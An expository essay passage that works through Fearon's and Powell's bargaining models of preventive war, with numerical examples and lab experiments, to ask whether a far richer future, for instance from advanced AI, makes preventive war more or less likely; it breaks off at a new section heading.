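# Whether a more valuable future changes the calculation for preventive war

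## The question and the parts of the calculation

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Its leaders compare what they could win by fighting today with what they would have to accept once their position has worsened. Both depend on how much there is to win or lose. If ordinary economic growth or some new technology makes the future far richer than anyone had assumed, does a preventive war become more attractive or less?

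One intuition is that a richer future gives everyone more to lose. War puts that whole future at risk, and a state that can count on a decent share of enormous wealth has little reason to gamble for the rest. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that a thousandfold growth in resources would make fighting over them look foolish, since it would mean risking a great deal to gain little that matters.

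The opposite intuition is that if the winner of a war decides who gets the future, a more valuable future is a larger prize, and a state gives up more by waiting past its best moment to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine a version of this worry. They ask whether the advantages of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities, could tempt states to fight, either to secure those advantages or to keep them from a rival.

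Each intuition is right about one part of the calculation, but neither settles the question alone, because a more valuable future increases both the possible losses and the possible gains. Comparing the two effects requires writing out the calculation, and the usual starting point is the puzzle of why wars happen at all.

### Why war is a puzzle

Bargaining theory studies how parties divide something when each has an alternative to agreeing. The political scientist James Fearon applied it to war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), using a small example. Two sides have $100 to divide. If they agree on a split, each keeps its part. Either side can instead go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. A side that fights therefore expects $50 minus $20, or $30.

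So neither side should accept less than $30. Every split from $31/$69 to $69/$31 gives both sides more than they expect from fighting. The splits that both sides prefer to war make up the bargaining range. It exists because the two expected values from war add up to only $60. Fighting destroys the other $40, which the two sides can share if they avoid war.

In the example, each side expects to come out $30 ahead by fighting, but fighting is still a mistake because both could do better by agreeing. Robert Powell calls this the inefficiency puzzle in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). The example undercuts a very common explanation of war, that states fight when the expected benefits exceed the expected costs. It also weakens the intuition about the larger prize, because a bigger pot raises the value of what the two sides could share without a fight as well as the value of fighting for it.

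If the pot grows to $100,000 and war still costs each side $20, each side expects $49,980 from fighting, and both prefer peace at any split that gives each of them more than that. The bargaining range is still $40 wide, but it has shrunk from 40 percent of the pot to 0.04 percent.

If the pot again rises to $100,000 but the war now costs each side $20,000, each side expects $30,000 from fighting. Both prefer any split that gives each more than $30,000 to war, and the range of such splits covers 40 percent of the pot, as it did when the pot was $100. So when the pot grows a thousandfold, the room for agreement, as a share of the pot, can shrink to almost nothing or stay the same, depending on what happens to the cost of war.

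This is easy to miss in the formal literature because the models usually set the value of winning everything at 1. Fearon points out that the cost terms therefore measure the cost of war relative to what a side could gain. Two states with little to win from each other would have high costs in this sense even if neither expected much damage. Anyone who applies such a formula to a richer future without changing the cost term has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the cost of war grows in proportion to the prize.

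Two well-informed sides that keep their promises would still find a split within a $40 range in a pot of $100,000, but such a narrow range leaves little room for error. Fearon gives the extreme case for the $100 pot, in which each side is certain that it would win. Each then values war at $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them $80. Milder overconfidence can also eliminate the range. With $100 at stake and costs of $20 for each side, the range disappears once each side puts its own chance of winning above 70 percent. With $100,000 at stake and the same costs, anything above 50.02 percent is enough, and real governments do not know their chances that precisely.

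Fearon's result rests on a few assumptions that seem mild. There must be a true probability that a given side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. The sides must not enjoy gambling. If they dislike it, the range of acceptable settlements gets wider, because a settlement avoids the gamble of war. They must also be able to divide what they are fighting over. Powell shows that this last assumption matters less than it seems, because two states that cannot divide a territory could still draw lots for it, with the same odds that a war would give them, and avoid the destruction. If they fight anyway, it is probably because the loser of the draw would not hand over the territory.

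### When power is about to shift

That difficulty about keeping to a deal is central to preventive war. Even if two sides agree exactly on the odds of winning and understand each other's aims, a bargain can still fail if those odds are about to change. The side whose chance of winning a war is about to increase is the rising state, and the other is the declining state.

The rising state does not want a war while it is still relatively weak, and would gladly promise to be moderate later if it is left alone now. But it will be able to demand more later, and no higher authority can hold it to its promise. The declining state can foresee this. Fearon stresses that it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it expects no attack. Two sides face a commitment problem when a deal they both prefer to war fails because one of them could not be held to it later.

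The declining state has a similar problem. If it could commit now to fighting next year rather than giving in to larger demands, its bargaining position would not weaken and it would have no reason to fight this year. But the rising state knows that next year the declining state will be better off giving in than fighting.

A rising state may avert a preventive attack if it can hand over part of the source of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let others make matching gains.

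Preventive war differs from preemptive war, in which a side attacks because striking first improves its odds in a war the enemy might otherwise start. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been more important in practice, and quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 "started as a preventive war, not a war of conquest."

Germany and Russia in 1914 illustrate the mechanism and its limits. German leaders feared where the growth of Russian military power would lead. A stronger Russia might never have attacked Germany or its ally Austria-Hungary, but it could have pushed harder in the Balkans, where Russian and Austrian interests collided. Leaders in Vienna and Berlin feared that a pro-Slav Russian policy there would destabilize the Austro-Hungarian Empire from within. In principle, Russia had good reason to promise restraint in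 the Balkans in exchange for peace while it was still catching up. Fearon thinks such a promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to tolerate a somewhat more aggressive policy, so Russia would have been tempted to pursue one.

On Fearon's reading, fear of a stronger Russia made German leaders much more willing to risk war, and their misjudgments of how Russia would respond helped bring the war about. At the start of the July crisis they seem to have hoped that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, which is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to fight Russia before it was too late. They also discounted Russian warnings. On July 18 the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote to the ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The warnings carried little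 information because states that are bluffing and states that mean to fight both have reason to sound determined. The preventive calculation is therefore one cause among several, and a change in it should make war more or less likely without determining whether it happens.

The same structure appears in recent writing on AI. In *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, Delaney grants that other countries would find a share in an economic "superabundance" created by AI far more attractive than risking a nuclear war. But Delaney says the first country to create this abundance might become too powerful for anyone to hold it to a promise to share. Abundance alone does not solve a commitment problem, because the declining state cares about the share it can count on.

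### The calculation in numbers

A second example adds time to the bargaining. Two states divide $100 a year for ten years. If they fight this year, the declining state has a 70 percent chance of winning and the rising state has a 30 percent chance. From next year on, the rising state's chance is 80 percent. Whoever wins a war takes everything from that year onward, and the war destroys a tenth of it.

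A war now is worth $630 to the declining state (70 percent of the $900 that survives) and $270 to the rising state. Many agreements would be better for both. For example, splitting every year's $100 into $68 for the declining state and $32 for the rising one gives them totals of $680 and $320.

From the second year, the rising state can expect $72 a year from fighting (80 percent of the $90 that survives), so it will not settle for $32. In peace, the declining state can count on at most $100 in the first year, if the rising state concedes everything, and $28 a year for the next nine years. That comes to $352, against $630 from a war now. The declining state therefore attacks, even though both states know of a deal that would have left them better off. Powell generalizes this reasoning into a condition on how large and how sudden a shift in power must be for bargaining to fail.

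The example contains all the quantities that the calculation needs. Most of the symbols follow Powell's usage.

| Symbol | Name and meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| V | Value at stake: the total worth of what the two sides divide, in one period or over all periods | $100 a year, $1,000 in all |
| p | Chance of winning: the probability that the rising state would win a war fought now | 0.3 |
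| Δ | Power shift: the amount by which the rising state's chance of winning will increase | 0.5 |
| d | Destroyed fraction: the share of the value at stake that a war destroys | 0.1 |
| C | Fixed cost: a loss from war that stays the same however large the value at stake is | 0 |
| δ | Discount factor: the weight, between 0 and 1, that a side gives to next period's value relative to this period's | 1 |

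The damage from a war can be described as a destroyed fraction of the pot or as a fixed cost, and the two descriptions give different results only when the pot changes size. In Fearon's example the two sides together lose $40 out of $100. One can call that a fixed cost of $20 each or a destroyed fraction of 0.4, and at even odds each side expects $30 from fighting under both descriptions. If the pot grows to $100,000, a fixed cost stays at $20 each, while a destroyed fraction of 0.4 raises the loss to $20,000 each. Most real wars presumably have some of each kind of damage. A campaign uses up fuel and ammunition whatever the territory is worth, while bombing a rich city destroys more than bombing a poor one.

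The discount factor matters because the rising state can hand over today's value at once but can only promise the rest. The ten-year example gives every year equal weight. Suppose instead that each side values next year's money at half of this year's, the year after at a quarter, and so on, so that δ is 0.5. A war now is then worth about $126 to the declining state, and the best peace it can count on is worth about $128. The declining state therefore chooses peace, because the $100 it can have immediately makes up most of what it cares about.

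## Why a common factor cancels

The ten-year example had a fixed sum to divide and a fixed end. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell uses a more general model, which makes it easier to see what happens when the sum changes. Two states divide a pie in every period, without end, and every pie has the same size, which Powell sets at 1. Either state can go to war instead. The winner then takes every pie from that period on, but the war destroys a fraction d of each one. The rising state would win a war now with probability p, and a war in any later period with probability p + Δ.

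Both states discount the future by a factor δ, so an endless stream of pies has a finite value of 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, the whole stream is worth ten of today's pies.

### What the declining state compares

If the declining state fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p and then owns whatever survives of each pie. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

If it waits, the best it can hope for in this period is the whole pie. After that the rising state is stronger, and by fighting it could expect an average of x = (p + Δ)(1 − d) per period. It will not settle for less than x, which leaves the declining state at most 1 − x in each later period, so its best payoff from waiting is

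1 + δ(1 − x)/(1 − δ).

The declining state attacks if fighting is worth more to it than waiting. If p = 0.3, Δ = 0.5, d = 0.2 and δ = 0.9, a war now is worth 5.6 pies to the declining state. The rising state will later insist on 0.64 of each pie, so waiting is worth at most 4.24 pies, and the declining state attacks.

Multiplying both payoffs by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives a single condition for war:

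(1 − d)[δ(p + Δ) − p] > d.

For very patient states, whose discount factor is close to 1, this becomes

Δ(1 − d) > d.

The left side is what the declining state gains per period by fighting at today's odds instead of tomorrow's, and the right side is what the war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of everything, the declining state fights only if 0.8Δ exceeds 0.2, which means the rising state's chance of winning has to increase by more than 0.25. Less patient states need a bigger shift before they fight.

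| Destroyed fraction (d) | Shift needed for war, very patient states | Shift needed for war, δ = 0.9 and p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.67 | no shift is large enough |
| 0.5 | no shift is large enough | no shift is large enough |

The last rows follow from a limit on the chance of winning, which cannot go above 1. A state that starts at 0.3 can gain at most 0.7. In this model, if war would destroy half of everything, even a rise from certain defeat to certain victory would not give the rising state's rival a reason to attack.

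Powell presents the condition as sufficient for war. In the version with a single shift in power, where the declining state makes the offers, the condition is also necessary, because below the threshold the declining state prefers a deal.

### Multiplying every pie

The table has no column for the size of the pie, and it does not need one. Let V be the value at stake in one period, so that each pie is worth V instead of 1. Fighting now gives the declining state

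V(1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ).

The rising state's later demand also grows, from x to xV, because a war would now win it a larger pie. The best payoff from waiting is therefore V in the first period and V − xV in each later one, which comes to

V[1 + δ(1 − x)/(1 − δ)].

V multiplies both payoffs, so dividing both by V leaves the original comparison. If each pie is worth $100 billion, the declining state in the example compares $560 billion from war with at most $424 billion from waiting. If each pie is worth a thousand times as much, it compares $560 trillion with at most $424 trillion. The state attacks in both cases because V doesn't affect the condition for war.

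These numbers reflect both intuitions from the start of the discussion. The declining state has more to lose from war, since its share of the destruction grows a thousandfold. It also has more to lose from waiting, but the share it will later have to give up grows by the same factor, so neither effect outweighs the other.

The size of the pie doesn't affect whether the declining state attacks, but war can still be its better option. With a power shift of 0.5, it attacks whether a pie is worth a dollar or a quadrillion dollars. If the shift is only 0.1 and the other numbers stay the same, waiting is worth up to 7.12 pies against 5.6 from war, so the state keeps the peace at every scale. The result therefore doesn't support the view that abundance will bring peace or the view that a bigger prize will bring war. A new technology could still change the decision by making power shift faster or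 by making war more or less destructive, but not by making everyone richer.

The gap between the two payoffs grows from $136 billion to $136 trillion, but the choice depends only on which payoff is larger. The size of the gap would matter if one payoff also included an amount that had not grown.

### The general condition

Powell's simple model assumes one sudden shift and a particular way of bargaining. *The Inefficient Use of Power* (Powell 2004) gives a more general result, which covers many kinds of bargaining between two sides who can commit to today's division but not to later ones. The result uses the payoff each side can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the model above, that is the expected payoff from going to war.

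Write B for the worth of the whole stream, M₁ for what the rising state can secure by force now, M₁′ for what it will be able to secure next period, and M₂ for what the declining state can secure now. Peaceful bargaining is sure to break down if

δM₁′ − M₁ > B − (M₁ + M₂).

The left side is the shift in power, measured as the change in what the rising state can get by force. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the whole stream after each state gets as much as it could secure by fighting. War follows when the shift is larger than the surplus.

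With the numbers used above, the stream is worth 10 pies. Fighting now is worth 2.4 pies to the rising state and 5.6 to the declining one, which leaves a surplus of 2, the fifth of the stream that war would destroy. Next period the rising state will be able to secure 6.4 pies, which are worth 5.76 today. That is 3.36 more than fighting now is worth to it, so the shift exceeds the surplus.

Adding M₁ to both sides and moving M₂ across gives the more memorable form M₂ + δM₁′ > B. The declining state can claim 5.6 pies now, and the rising state can soon claim 5.76. These claims total 11.36 pies, but there are only 10, so no division can satisfy both.

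If every pie becomes V times as large, B is multiplied by V. So are M₁, M₁′ and M₂, as long as each is a probability times a surviving share of the total. Both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor, so it holds in exactly the same cases as before.

The cancellation also applies outside preventive war between states, because Powell shows that the same condition explains breakdowns in models of coups, civil wars and political parties that limit their successors' choices. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's model of coups, the rich seize power in bad times because the poor will have no reason to keep taxes low once normal times return. A coup destroys a fraction of the period's income, so doubling every income, in good times and bad, would not change the decision.

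The total value at stake is also absent from Powell's condition for preemptive war. If attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by f and being attacked lowers it by f, patient states cannot avoid war when 2f(1 − d) > d.

### Shifts that last for many years

A rise of more than 0.25 in the chance of winning from one period to the next is large. Powell suggests that differences in economic growth change military power too slowly to cause war through this mechanism, though he adds that it is hard to find plausible numbers for such a simple model. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Colin Krainin, 2017) extends Powell's analysis to shifts that continue over many periods, and shows that a slow shift can also lead to war if it lasts long enough.

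This is because the declining state can look more than one period ahead. Suppose the rising state's chance of winning goes from 0.3 to 0.8 in ten yearly steps of 0.05. The discount factor is 0.99, so the whole stream is worth 100 pies, and war destroys a fifth of that value. A war now gives the declining state 56 pies. In a year, the rising state can secure 28 pies, or slightly less in today's terms, which leaves more than 72 for the declining state. So if the declining state looks only one year ahead, there is plenty of room for a deal.

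In ten years, though, the rising state will be able to secure 64 pies, which are worth about 58 today. Even if the declining state took every pie until then, it could count on at most 42 in all. That is less than 56, so the declining state attacks, even though no single year's shift comes near the threshold.

The general form of this comparison, for a shift that takes k periods and ends at a chance pₖ, is

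(1 − d)(δᵏpₖ − p) > d.

For very patient states, the total shift matters and its speed hardly does. Speed matters more to less patient states. With a discount factor of 0.9, the ten-year shift in the example gives no reason to attack, because an outcome ten years away carries only about a third of the weight of one today.

V does not appear in this condition either. Multiplying every pie by a thousand turns 56 against 42 into 56,000 against 42,000. The only new quantity is the number of periods, which enters through the discount factor. The assumption that every pie grows by the same factor is harder to satisfy when the shift is long, because it has to hold for the whole decade. If the later pies grow more than the early ones, V is no longer common to all the terms.

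### Two meanings of scaling

A shorter argument seems to reach the same conclusion, but it is wrong. The argument is that utilities have no natural unit, so the size of the future can never matter to a rational state. Decision theorists describe preferences with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that a person prefers the gamble with the higher average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that preferences fix this function only up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying all the numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, leaves the preferences they describe unchanged.

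Arbital's *Utility function* describes someone who assigns a utility of 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. This person prefers a sure vanilla, with an expected utility of 5, to an even chance of chocolate or nothing, with 4, but would rather have a 70 percent chance of chocolate, with 5.6. Multiplying all three utilities by 12 changes none of these preferences, because they depend only on the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. The gap between vanilla and chocolate is still 60 percent as large as the gap between nothing and vanilla.

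Multiplying the utilities by 12 changes only their units, not how much ice cream anyone gets. Whether a person would make the same choices with twelve scoops instead of one depends on their tastes, not on how utility is scaled.

Suppose a stranded traveler needs $60 for a ticket home and cares about nothing else tonight. Offered either $40 for certain or an even chance of $100, the traveler gambles, because $40 won't buy the ticket. If both sums are ten times as large, the traveler takes the certain $400. The decision changes because the sums grew while the ticket price stayed the same. Multiplying the traveler's utilities by a common positive factor would not have changed it.

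Fearon loses no generality by setting the value of winning everything at 1, because this only relabels the prize. After the world becomes richer, we can call the larger prize 1 again, but we must then adjust the cost terms and the attitude to risk to fit it. The cancellation shown above concerns real resources, so it depends on how the world and the two states' preferences change as resources grow.

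If enlarging all resources multiplies the utility of every outcome by the same positive number, then, like relabelling the utility scale, it doesn't change choices. This happens in Powell's model, where a state's utility is the amount of pie it gets.

### What has to grow together

Proportional scaling means multiplying every outcome in the calculation by the same number, including the losses and the present. For a richer future to leave the decision about war unchanged, these things are enough:

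- The damage from war grows with the pie, as a destroyed fraction does and a fixed cost does not. Some of Powell's own models need care here. One that he discusses in *The Inefficient Use of Power* subtracts a set amount for fighting while treating all the territory as worth 1, so it has the same property only if that amount rises with the territory's value.
- The winner's gains grow equally, so that victory brings the same share of a larger total.
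- The fallback, what a side still has if it fights and loses, grows too. In Powell's model the loser gets nothing, and a thousand times nothing is still nothing. A loser that kept a tenth of each pie would not disturb the result, but one that kept a homeland worth a set sum would.
- The present grows along with the future.
- The odds, the power shift and the discount factor do not depend on V. In practice a bigger prize may draw more spending on arms, which could change the odds.
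- Both states respond to proportions. They need not be indifferent to risk. If a state's utility is the square root of what it gets, for instance, a thousandfold increase in resources multiplies every utility by about 32. Such a state dislikes the gamble of war, so it takes a larger shift in power to make it fight, but that larger threshold is the same at every V. The square root is one example of constant relative risk aversion, under which attitudes to gambles over percentages of wealth do not depend on how rich one is.

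A common factor cancels only if it multiplies today's pie as well as the future ones, which is easy to overlook when every pie has the same size. A later paper, Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, lets the pies vary. Each period's pie is good or bad by chance, and a war destroys all of today's pie and a fraction of the expected future ones. To keep the peace, the side that is gaining power has to give its rival enough out of today's pie. The amount that the rival requires depends on how much it would win in the future by fighting now, so war is more likely when today's pie is small. Multiplying today's pie and all the future ones by the same number multiplies both the amount the rival requires and the amount available to give it by that number.

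Powell's main model also leaves out the cost of keeping the peace. States pay for armies even when nobody attacks, and Powell separately describes how this burden can cause war. Eisenhower raised the possibility in a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles. He thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union but feared that paying for deterrence indefinitely might "drive us to war" or into dictatorship. In Powell's version, even if power does not shift, two patient states cannot both prefer peace if war would destroy a smaller share of resources than they together spend on arms.

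The value at stake cancels here too if military budgets grow in proportion to wealth. But if a world ten times richer could deter attacks with the same forces as before, those forces would take up a tenth of their former share of resources, and this reason for war would weaken.

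## When the damage does not grow with the value

Powell models the damage from war as a fraction of every pie, so war destroys more when the pies are larger. In the model of preventive war in Fearon's 1995 article, each state that fights instead loses a fixed amount, C, once. The winner then receives every pie in full.

Fearon's model also changes who makes the offers. The rising state proposes how to divide each pie, and the declining state accepts or fights. After the rising state's chance of winning has gone up from p₁ to p₂, it demands as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves its rival only what a war would bring by then. If each pie is worth V, fighting now is worth

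(1 − p₁)V/(1 − δ) − C

to the declining state. Waiting gives it at most the whole of today's pie, plus the value of a war one period later at worse odds:

V + δ[(1 − p₂)V/(1 − δ) − C].

Fighting now is the better choice when

δp₂ − p₁ > (C/V)(1 − δ)².

Fearon's inequality has C where this one has C/V, because his pies are worth 1 and his cost term already means "costs for war relative to any possible benefits". If V rises and C stays the same, the right side shrinks while the left side is unchanged, so a richer future makes preventive war easier to justify.

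### A small example

Suppose δ is 0.9, the rising state's chance of winning is about to rise from 0.42 to 0.5, and war does 4 units of damage to the declining state.

| Value of each pie (V) | Cost of war (C) | Fighting now | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8 | 1.9 | Wait |
| 2 | 4 | 7.6 | 7.4 | Fight |
| 2 | 8 | 3.6 | 3.8 | Wait |

If each period's pie is worth 1, the whole stream is worth 10. A war now would give the declining state 58 percent of the stream minus the war's cost of 4, or 1.8. A war next period would give it half the stream minus the same cost, or 1, which is worth 0.9 today. Since the state also gets today's pie if it waits, waiting is worth 1.9, and it keeps the peace. It would go to war if the pies doubled in value while the cost of war stayed at 4, but not if the cost doubled too.

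This modest shift can start a war even though fighting would lose the declining state 4 out of 20, a fifth of the stream, because it would lose most of that 4 by staying at peace too. Its rival knows how much the declining state would lose in a war and demands correspondingly more in every later period. In today's terms, waiting loses the declining state 3.6, so the damage from war deters it only by the remaining 0.4. Fighting at today's odds gains it 0.3 for each unit of V, and this gain matches the 0.4 when V is about 1.33.

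That threshold depends heavily on who makes the offers. If the declining state makes them, as in Powell's version, it keeps what both sides save by avoiding war. Suppose war does damage of 4 to the rising state too. The declining state then attacks only if the pies are worth more than about 25. A larger V still pushes toward war, but the threshold is much higher.

A larger V can make the cost of war negligible, but it can't create a motive for war where there was none. The left side of the inequality has to be positive, which in the example requires the rising state's chance to go above about 0.467. If it rises only to 0.46, a declining state with pies worth 1,000 would get 5,796 from fighting and about 5,856 from waiting. Having the whole of today's pie is worth more to that state than avoiding the small loss of power, however large V is.

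Patience makes war more likely, as it does in Powell's model. If δ rises to 0.99 while each pie is worth 1 and war still destroys 40 percent of the stream, the right side of the inequality falls from 0.04 to 0.004 and the left side rises from 0.03 to 0.075. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested this prediction in a laboratory bargaining game with shifting power and found that bargaining broke down more often when the players were more likely to keep interacting.

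### Three ways damage can grow

If the lump sum C varies with the value at stake V, the inequality depends on C(V)/V, and so on whether the damage grows more slowly than the value, at the same rate, or faster.

Suppose two states divide $100 billion of income a year, and a war would permanently destroy $20 billion of it. A new technology then adds income from the first year on. How this changes the case for war depends on what a war would do to the new income. A war might leave the new income intact, so that the damage stays capped at $20 billion a year. It might destroy a fifth of the new income, as it would of the old. Or it might end the new technology, along with everything it would have produced.

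The percentages in the table are the shares of total income that war destroys. The numbers in brackets are the increases in the rising state's chance of winning that would make a very patient declining state attack, according to Powell's condition.

| New income per year | Damage capped at $20 billion | Damage of one fifth | Old damage plus all new income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% (0.25) | 20% (0.25) | 20% (0.25) |
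| $100 billion | 10% (0.11) | 20% (0.25) | 60% (no shift is large enough) |
| $900 billion | 2% (0.02) | 20% (0.25) | 92% (no shift is large enough) |

If the damage is capped, a tenfold increase in income makes a shift of just over two percentage points enough for war. If war would close off the new income, the same increase removes the reason to attack entirely. The states and the prize are the same in both columns, so we can infer very little about the incentive to attack from the size of the prize alone.

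The right column depends on where the new wealth is and what it needs to survive. Armies could fight over a remote oil field and leave most of the oil in the ground. An industry that relies on trade between the two states, or on skilled people who would flee, might not survive. And a state that can't shield its cities from nuclear weapons may lose most of what it has, however rich it becomes.

Damage can't grow faster than the value forever, because a war can't destroy more than everything the two sides are dividing. When the damage nears that limit, the chance of winning hardly matters, because the winner gets almost nothing.

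For a war that does both kinds of damage, adding a destroyed fraction d to Fearon's model gives the condition

(1 − d)(δp₂ − p₁) − d(1 − δ) > (C/V)(1 − δ)².

With the numbers from the small example and a fixed cost of 4, the declining state attacks once V exceeds 1.33 if war destroys no part of the pies. If war destroys a tenth of every pie, V has to exceed about 2.4, and if it destroys a fifth, V has to exceed 10. If war destroys more than about 0.23 of every pie, the left side is negative and the state never attacks, however large V is.

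Growth makes war more tempting only by shrinking the fixed part of its cost relative to the value at stake. Once that part is negligible, further growth has almost no effect. A world that is already rich compared with the price of a military campaign may be close to that point, and assuming that damage is proportional to value would then be a decent approximation.

### A chance of losing everything

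People who expect a valuable future to discourage war are often thinking of a catastrophe that ruins both sides for good, which would be worse the more the future is worth. Suppose a war has a probability q of causing such a catastrophe and otherwise does no damage. For both states and in every period, this risk multiplies the value of fighting by 1 − q, just as destroying a fraction d of the value multiplies it by 1 − d.

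Suppose the stream of pies is worth $1 trillion and q is 10 percent. The expected loss from catastrophe is $100 billion. If the stream becomes worth $1,000 trillion, the expected loss is $100 trillion, which is still 10 percent of the total. A very patient declining state needs a shift of about 0.11 to attack in either case. If the war would also destroy a tenth of everything when it didn't end in catastrophe, the combined expected loss would be 19 percent and the required shift would be about 0.23, whatever V is.

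A fixed probability of losing everything therefore means an expected loss proportional to V. That may be an excellent reason not to fight, but it was an equally good reason when the world was poorer, at least for a state whose attitude to gambles over percentages of its wealth doesn't change as it gets richer.

The equivalence could fail in two ways. First, the probability q might rise with V, perhaps because the technology that creates the wealth also creates worse weapons. If q rises from 10 to 30 percent, the required shift rises from 0.11 to 0.43. In this case the extra danger discourages war, and the extra wealth has no effect of its own.

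The catastrophe might instead destroy something whose worth doesn't depend on V. The value leaders place on their own survival or their citizens' lives may stay the same as the economy grows. A 10 percent chance of losing that is a fixed expected loss, which V outweighs more easily as V grows.

### Experiments on the cost of fighting

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) studied a two-stage version of the problem in the laboratory. Two players bargain over two pies, one at each stage, and each pie is worth one unit. The rising player makes an offer at each stage, and the declining player accepts or fights. A fight at either stage cancels any earlier division. The winner takes both pies, and each player pays a fixed cost C.

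In peace, the declining player can count on at most the whole first pie, because it would gain nothing by fighting at the second stage and the rising player therefore has no need to offer it more. Fighting at the start is worth 2(1 − p) − C, where p is the rising player's chance of winning at that point and C is the cost of fighting. The theory predicts war if this is more than 1, the value of the first pie. With p at 0.3 and a cost of 0.5, fighting is worth 0.9, so the players should keep the peace. If each pie were worth 2 and the cost stayed the same, fighting would be worth 2.3, compared with at most 2 from peace.

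Abbink and his co-authors varied the cost of war and kept the pies the same size. To a player who cares only about average winnings, halving the cost has the same effect on the choice as doubling the pies. High costs almost eliminated preventive wars when the rising player offered as much as possible at the first stage, and low costs made wars more likely. Across their earlier treatments, which varied the power shift and the ability to commit, behavior differed much less sharply than the theory predicts. Real decisions probably don't change abruptly at a threshold, so a falling C/V should raise the risk of war gradually.

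Dong and Huang (2026), in *Pre-Analysis Plan*, describe a further experiment in which the prize and the cost both change. They use economic integration between two countries as the reason for the growth. The declining player has a 60 percent chance of winning at the first stage, and some treatments add an option to impose sanctions. Without that option, the calculation is as follows:

| First pot | Second pot | Cost of fighting | Value of fighting at once | Most that peace guarantees | Prediction |
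|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 18 | 8 | 10 | 12 | Peace |
| 13 | 27 | 9 | 15 | 13 | War |
| 20 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 20 | Peace |

Between the middle row and the last, the damage from fighting grows by two thirds while the total prize grows by a quarter. If the damage had stayed at 9, fighting over the largest prize would be worth 21, compared with 20 for peace, so the predicted return to peace depends on the extra damage. The earlier step from peace to war has more to do with timing, because the first pot grows by only one point while the second grows by nine. Even if the damage had grown in proportion to the total prize, fighting would still be slightly better than peace.

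### When more arms mean more damage

So far we have assumed that neither side chooses how much damage the war does, but the damage could depend on how heavily the two sides have armed. Smith, Houser and colleagues point out in *The Costs of Conflict* that most economic models of conflict leave this out, as if a fistfight destroyed as much as a battle with tanks and missiles.

In their model, two sides compete for a resource worth V in each of n rounds. Each buys arms at the start. They can then share the resource in proportion to their arms, but each has to go on paying for its arms in every round to protect its share. If they fight, the arms determine the odds, the winner keeps what is left of the resource for good, and neither pays for arms again. Let A be their combined spending on arms in one round. If a fight destroys a fixed fraction d of the resource, peace is better for both when

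V > (n − 1)A/(nd).

Heavier arming makes war more attractive here, because it increases the burden of an armed peace but not that of a war. But suppose each unit of arms destroys a fraction k of the resource, so a war destroys a fraction kA of it. Then A cancels out of the comparison, and peace is better when V > (n − 1)/(nk).

In both versions a larger V favors peace, whereas with Fearon's lump sum it favors war. The results differ because Fearon's model keeps the cost of war fixed as the resource grows, while these versions keep the yearly cost of staying armed fixed.

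Smith and colleagues tested the model on 108 students at George Mason University. A computer paired them at random for eight matches. In each match, both players could buy up to five units of arms at 10 experimental dollars each, saw what the other had bought, and then chose to share or fight. The prize was 100 experimental dollars a round, and after every round there was a 75 percent chance of another, which makes four rounds on average. In one version, fighting destroyed 10 dollars of the prize in every round for each unit of arms that either player had bought. In the other, it always destroyed 10 dollars.

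The students chose to fight 37.5 percent of the time when damage rose with arms and 72.4 percent of the time when it was fixed. The share who fought in every match of a version was 11.7 percent with rising damage and 43.7 percent with fixed damage.

The two versions differed in both what determined the damage and how destructive a typical fight was. Students in the rising-damage version bought about three units each, so a fight between two typical players destroyed about 60 of the 100 dollars, six times as much as in the other version. With three units each, four rounds of peace are worth 80 dollars per player in both versions. A fight is worth 50 on average if damage rises with arms, and 150 if damage is fixed. The experiment is good evidence that people fight less when fighting destroys more of a given prize, but weaker evidence on whether the link between damage and arms matters for any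 other reason.

Smith and colleagues also raised the price of arms from 10 dollars to 30. Where damage depended on arms, the share of decisions to fight rose from 37.5 to 55 percent. An armed peace now cost more, and the students bought only about two units of arms each, so their fights did less damage. Where damage was fixed, the higher price made no clear difference. The researchers couldn't rule out that the students took more risks at the higher price because the rules rounded negative earnings up to zero.

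The prize was always 100 dollars, so the experiment doesn't show directly what a more valuable future would do. Its effect would depend on how much the two sides arm in response. Suppose each has two units, and a war would destroy 40 of the 100 dollars. The prize then doubles to 200:

- If neither side buys more arms and each unit still destroys 10 dollars, the damage stays at 40, which is now a fifth of the prize.
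- If both double their arms and each unit destroys 10 dollars, the damage is 80, the same share as before.
- If both double their arms and each unit destroys a tenth of whatever the prize is worth, the damage is 160, or four fifths.

An arms race over a richer future could therefore make war less tempting if the weapons would destroy the wealth both sides want. Weapons that disable an enemy's forces but spare its economy wouldn't have this effect.

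The losing side may also be able to add to the damage. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which subjects cooperated more when the loser of a fight could destroy some or all of the prize before the winner took it. A loser who can destroy any share of a prize can destroy the same share of a larger one, which makes the damage closer to proportional to the prize's value.

### Demands made without knowing the other side's position

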